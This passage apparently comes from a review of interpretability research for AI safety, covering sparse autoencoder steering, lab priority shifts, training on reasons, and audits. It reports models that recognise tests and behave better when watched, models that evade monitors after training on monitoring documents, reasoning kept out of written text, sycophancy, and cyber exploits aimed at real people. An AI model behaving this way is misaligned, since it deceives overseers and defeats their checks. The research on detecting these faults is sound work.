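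They steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the answers as AxBench does. With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about 0.6, matching LoRA's score in AxBench, where SAEs had scored 0.17. The method also worked on four forums and one layer that they had not used to tune it. When they steered with random features and the old labels, the scores were about as low as the SAE scores in AxBench, so the gain came mainly from the choice of features and labels.

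However, LoRA was not tested on the new labels, which are common subjects that are easier to write about than many AxBench concepts. Prompting scored higher on these labels than on the AxBench concepts, and LoRA might have too. The LoRA score that SAE steering matched therefore came from a harder list, and prompting still scored higher than SAE steering on the new labels.

SAE steering did better on the concept score alone, where it nearly matched prompting. It put the right subject into the text, but the model followed the request less well and wrote less fluently. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than in products. It gives researchers a causal test of a feature's label. If amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label reflects more than a coincidence in the data.

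Their selection also relied on human labels, even though one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they work without labels. Researchers may be able to choose features by examining the model itself. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. Choosing features this way would make better use of an explanation, because the choice would be based on how the model works.

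### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind, which had trained the SAEs used in both studies, became less hopeful about SAEs in 2025. Kramár and others on its interpretability team published a progress update titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team also gave up its wider aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, in favour of solving particular safety problems and checking progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

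They blame much of their slow progress in 2024 on their choice of metric. They had been improving how closely an SAE could reproduce activations for a given number of active features. Nobody expected a perfect score, though it would have been valuable, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error would let a developer do.

The team learned more from practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning. The failed prediction damages the proposal more, because developers hope to use explanations to work out which fixes will hold in new situations.

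Nanda and colleagues now tie their projects to a *proxy task*, a measurable problem whose solution would be evidence of progress on the real one. In focused projects they start from such a task, while in exploratory projects they follow their curiosity first and later use a task to check their findings. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning before inventing anything more complex. The team says full reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though they don't call it useless.

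A main example of successful steering is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic subtracted a direction representing the suspicion of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Some of the rise may have come from the disturbance that any steering causes. Still, prompting is an awkward substitute, because telling the model that it is not in a test may make it more suspicious.

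An alternative to steering is to make the tests more realistic, which requires no access to the model's internals. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, reports that replaying real conversations and simulating deployments measures misbehaviour more accurately. Steering has the advantage when a model can still distinguish tests from real use, or when developers have no suitable real conversations to replay.

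A commenter on the DeepMind post objects to the new approach on the grounds that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for how they will be useful, and that asking for results within ten years would have discouraged Newton or Darwin. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability takes extra work, but the new approach judges it by the same scores as methods that don't require that work. The projects that survive are then the ones that score well, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works.

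The complaint is partly valid for basic research, but a developer choosing how to make next month's model safer still has to use those scores. A worse score today doesn't rule out a better method later, so the DeepMind results are a stronger argument against relying on SAEs than against studying models.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Improving the training data can be a stronger alternative to explanation-based steering than prompting is, because its effect stays in the model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested several kinds of training data on older Claude models. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested its own behaviour in fictional dilemmas. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though a model can give sound advice about someone else's conduct and still behave badly itself.

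Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. *AI Safety at the Frontier* concludes that alignment training carries over better when it uses varied settings and teaches reasons as well as the right behaviour.

The most informative part of the design is a comparison with training directly on cases like those in the test. That training improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought that both approaches worked. With the audits, the developer could distinguish them without an explanation of what either kind of training had changed inside the model.

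This directly challenges the proposal. The researchers wanted a change that would hold in new situations, and they found one by varying the data and testing widely, without needing a refusal direction, an SAE or a probe.

The near-zero result calls for caution because it comes from one test, and Sonnet 4.5 also scored zero on tests it had learned to recognise. Training on documents can cause that problem too. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, other researchers found that training data describing how developers monitor and evaluate models makes the models evade monitors and look safer on benchmarks. Documents about good conduct don't necessarily have this effect, but a low score can't rule it out.

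The results also don't explain why giving advice changed the model's own conduct. Perhaps the advice strengthened a character who both recommends and does the right thing, much as bad car advice seems to strengthen a malicious one. Without an explanation, a developer with a new kind of data has to train on it and rerun the tests.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's experience since then suggests that such successes are not typical. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

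This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*. Much training data doesn't generalise well, and developers can't yet reliably tell before training which data will. An explanation that predicted this would save them a lot of trial and error. Lindsey says the team's current subjects include generalisation, monitoring and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

In the update, the team also gives up full explanation as its main aim. For years it tried to break models into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together, which has proved difficult. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Two of the largest interpretability teams have made much the same move within a year of each other.

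Cammarata reads this record differently, arguing that models looked tangled partly because of faults in early designs. Almost no neurons were interpretable in the last layer of the image model that researchers first studied. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of that layer's neurons interpretable. If language models are similar, both teams may have moved away too early. But finding interpretable neurons in an image model's last layer is still far from explaining why a language model wrote a harmful answer.

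Anthropic's main reason for still looking inside models is that their outputs may become less revealing, which would leave methods that only read text with less evidence. Developers often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has reported a similar concern, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning being harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

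### What the laboratories use in practice

The laboratories' published accounts describe using model internals mainly for audits, investigations and monitoring. Before release, Anthropic steers models to reduce their suspicion that they are being tested, and it used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Its interpretability team has also looked for the causes of incidents, including cyber exploits that Claude directed at real people and systems.

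According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses tools that put activations into words to monitor models in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is unsurprising because they can invent details. A monitor that sometimes invents details can still be useful if someone checks its warnings.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments and adversarial audits. It groups these methods by what developers examine, without specifying whether they read text, activations or both.

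Much less is public about the use of internals to train deployed models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions using rewards based on what it wrote. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic says its training researchers develop methods, environments and datasets, which neither confirms nor rules out training on readings of activations. Most experiments that use a detector's score in the reward, such as Goodfire's work on hallucinations, involve open models in research settings.

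Audits can affect training indirectly, as when descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to faulty training examples. Correcting such examples does not directly reward the model for fooling the tool that wrote the descriptions, so it avoids much of the risk of training on a detector.

### A defence of interpretability, with a concession

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and coauthor of *AxBench*, has a useful perspective because he defends interpretability research but has also helped produce some of its most awkward results. Potts (2025) answers several common objections to the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

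Some sceptics say that good models must be too complex to understand. Potts replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can run experiments on a model that no biologist could run on an animal, but that doesn't guarantee a short explanation. ARC still only partly understands a model with 432 parameters.

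Potts disputes some critics' claim that interpretability never improves anything. One of his counterexamples is a method for visualising image networks that led to a record-setting classifier in 2013. He also counts as interpretability informal studies of how networks behave, such as the work that led to better ways of representing word order in long texts. This broad definition makes his argument easier to defend but less relevant here. Careful analysis has clearly helped developers build better models, but it doesn't follow that finding a feature or a circuit makes their completions safer.

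A related objection is based on the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods given more computing power tend to beat systems designed around human knowledge. Potts answers that analysis can show which simple method will scale and need not lead to hand-built systems.

Potts largely concedes that safety gains so far have come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, studying the model's internals played no part in the fix.

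If his livelihood depended on a model's safety, Potts would pay for a huge amount of adversarial testing now and invest seriously in interpretability for later. He expects behavioural tests to fail eventually, as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Lindsey's evidence about reasoning that models do not write down suggests that this failure may be getting closer.

### Where looking inside has an advantage

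Looking inside the model has an advantage when nobody has labels, or even a name, for the fault. The audit of Dolci found praise for nonsensical physics and invented links this way. AxBench gave every method a concept already described in words, which suited prompting well, but a developer can't write a prompt against a habit that nobody has noticed. The advantage shrinks quickly once someone has collected examples. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that trained classifiers usually beat neurons chosen without labels.

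Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of search more directly. They asked AI agents to work out what was wrong with a model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than the baselines. They could also succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, which outside auditors often can't see. The test is artificial because the fault was planted, but the agents had to do the whole investigation themselves.

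Looking inside the model also has an advantage over behavioural methods when the reason for a completion never appears in the text. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes took a conversation to be a test without mentioning it. A behavioural researcher can vary the prompt and see what changes the answer. This is often enough, but it requires guessing the hidden reason first, and if the model behaves identically for good and bad reasons, the researcher has nothing to compare. Looking inside can suggest a reason, and varying the prompt can then help to check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both methods.

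The third advantage is control over strength. With steering, a developer sets the strength as a number, whereas a developer writing a prompt can ask for a little more caution but can't easily ask for 10% more. In AxBench, however, every steering method got steadily worse at following the request as the strength increased.

Fine control doesn't always require looking inside the model. The penalty in reward shaping is adjustable and can be based on a score from a model that reads only the answer. Inoculation prompting has no comparable setting, but a developer would probably try it first because it takes only a sentence to set up.
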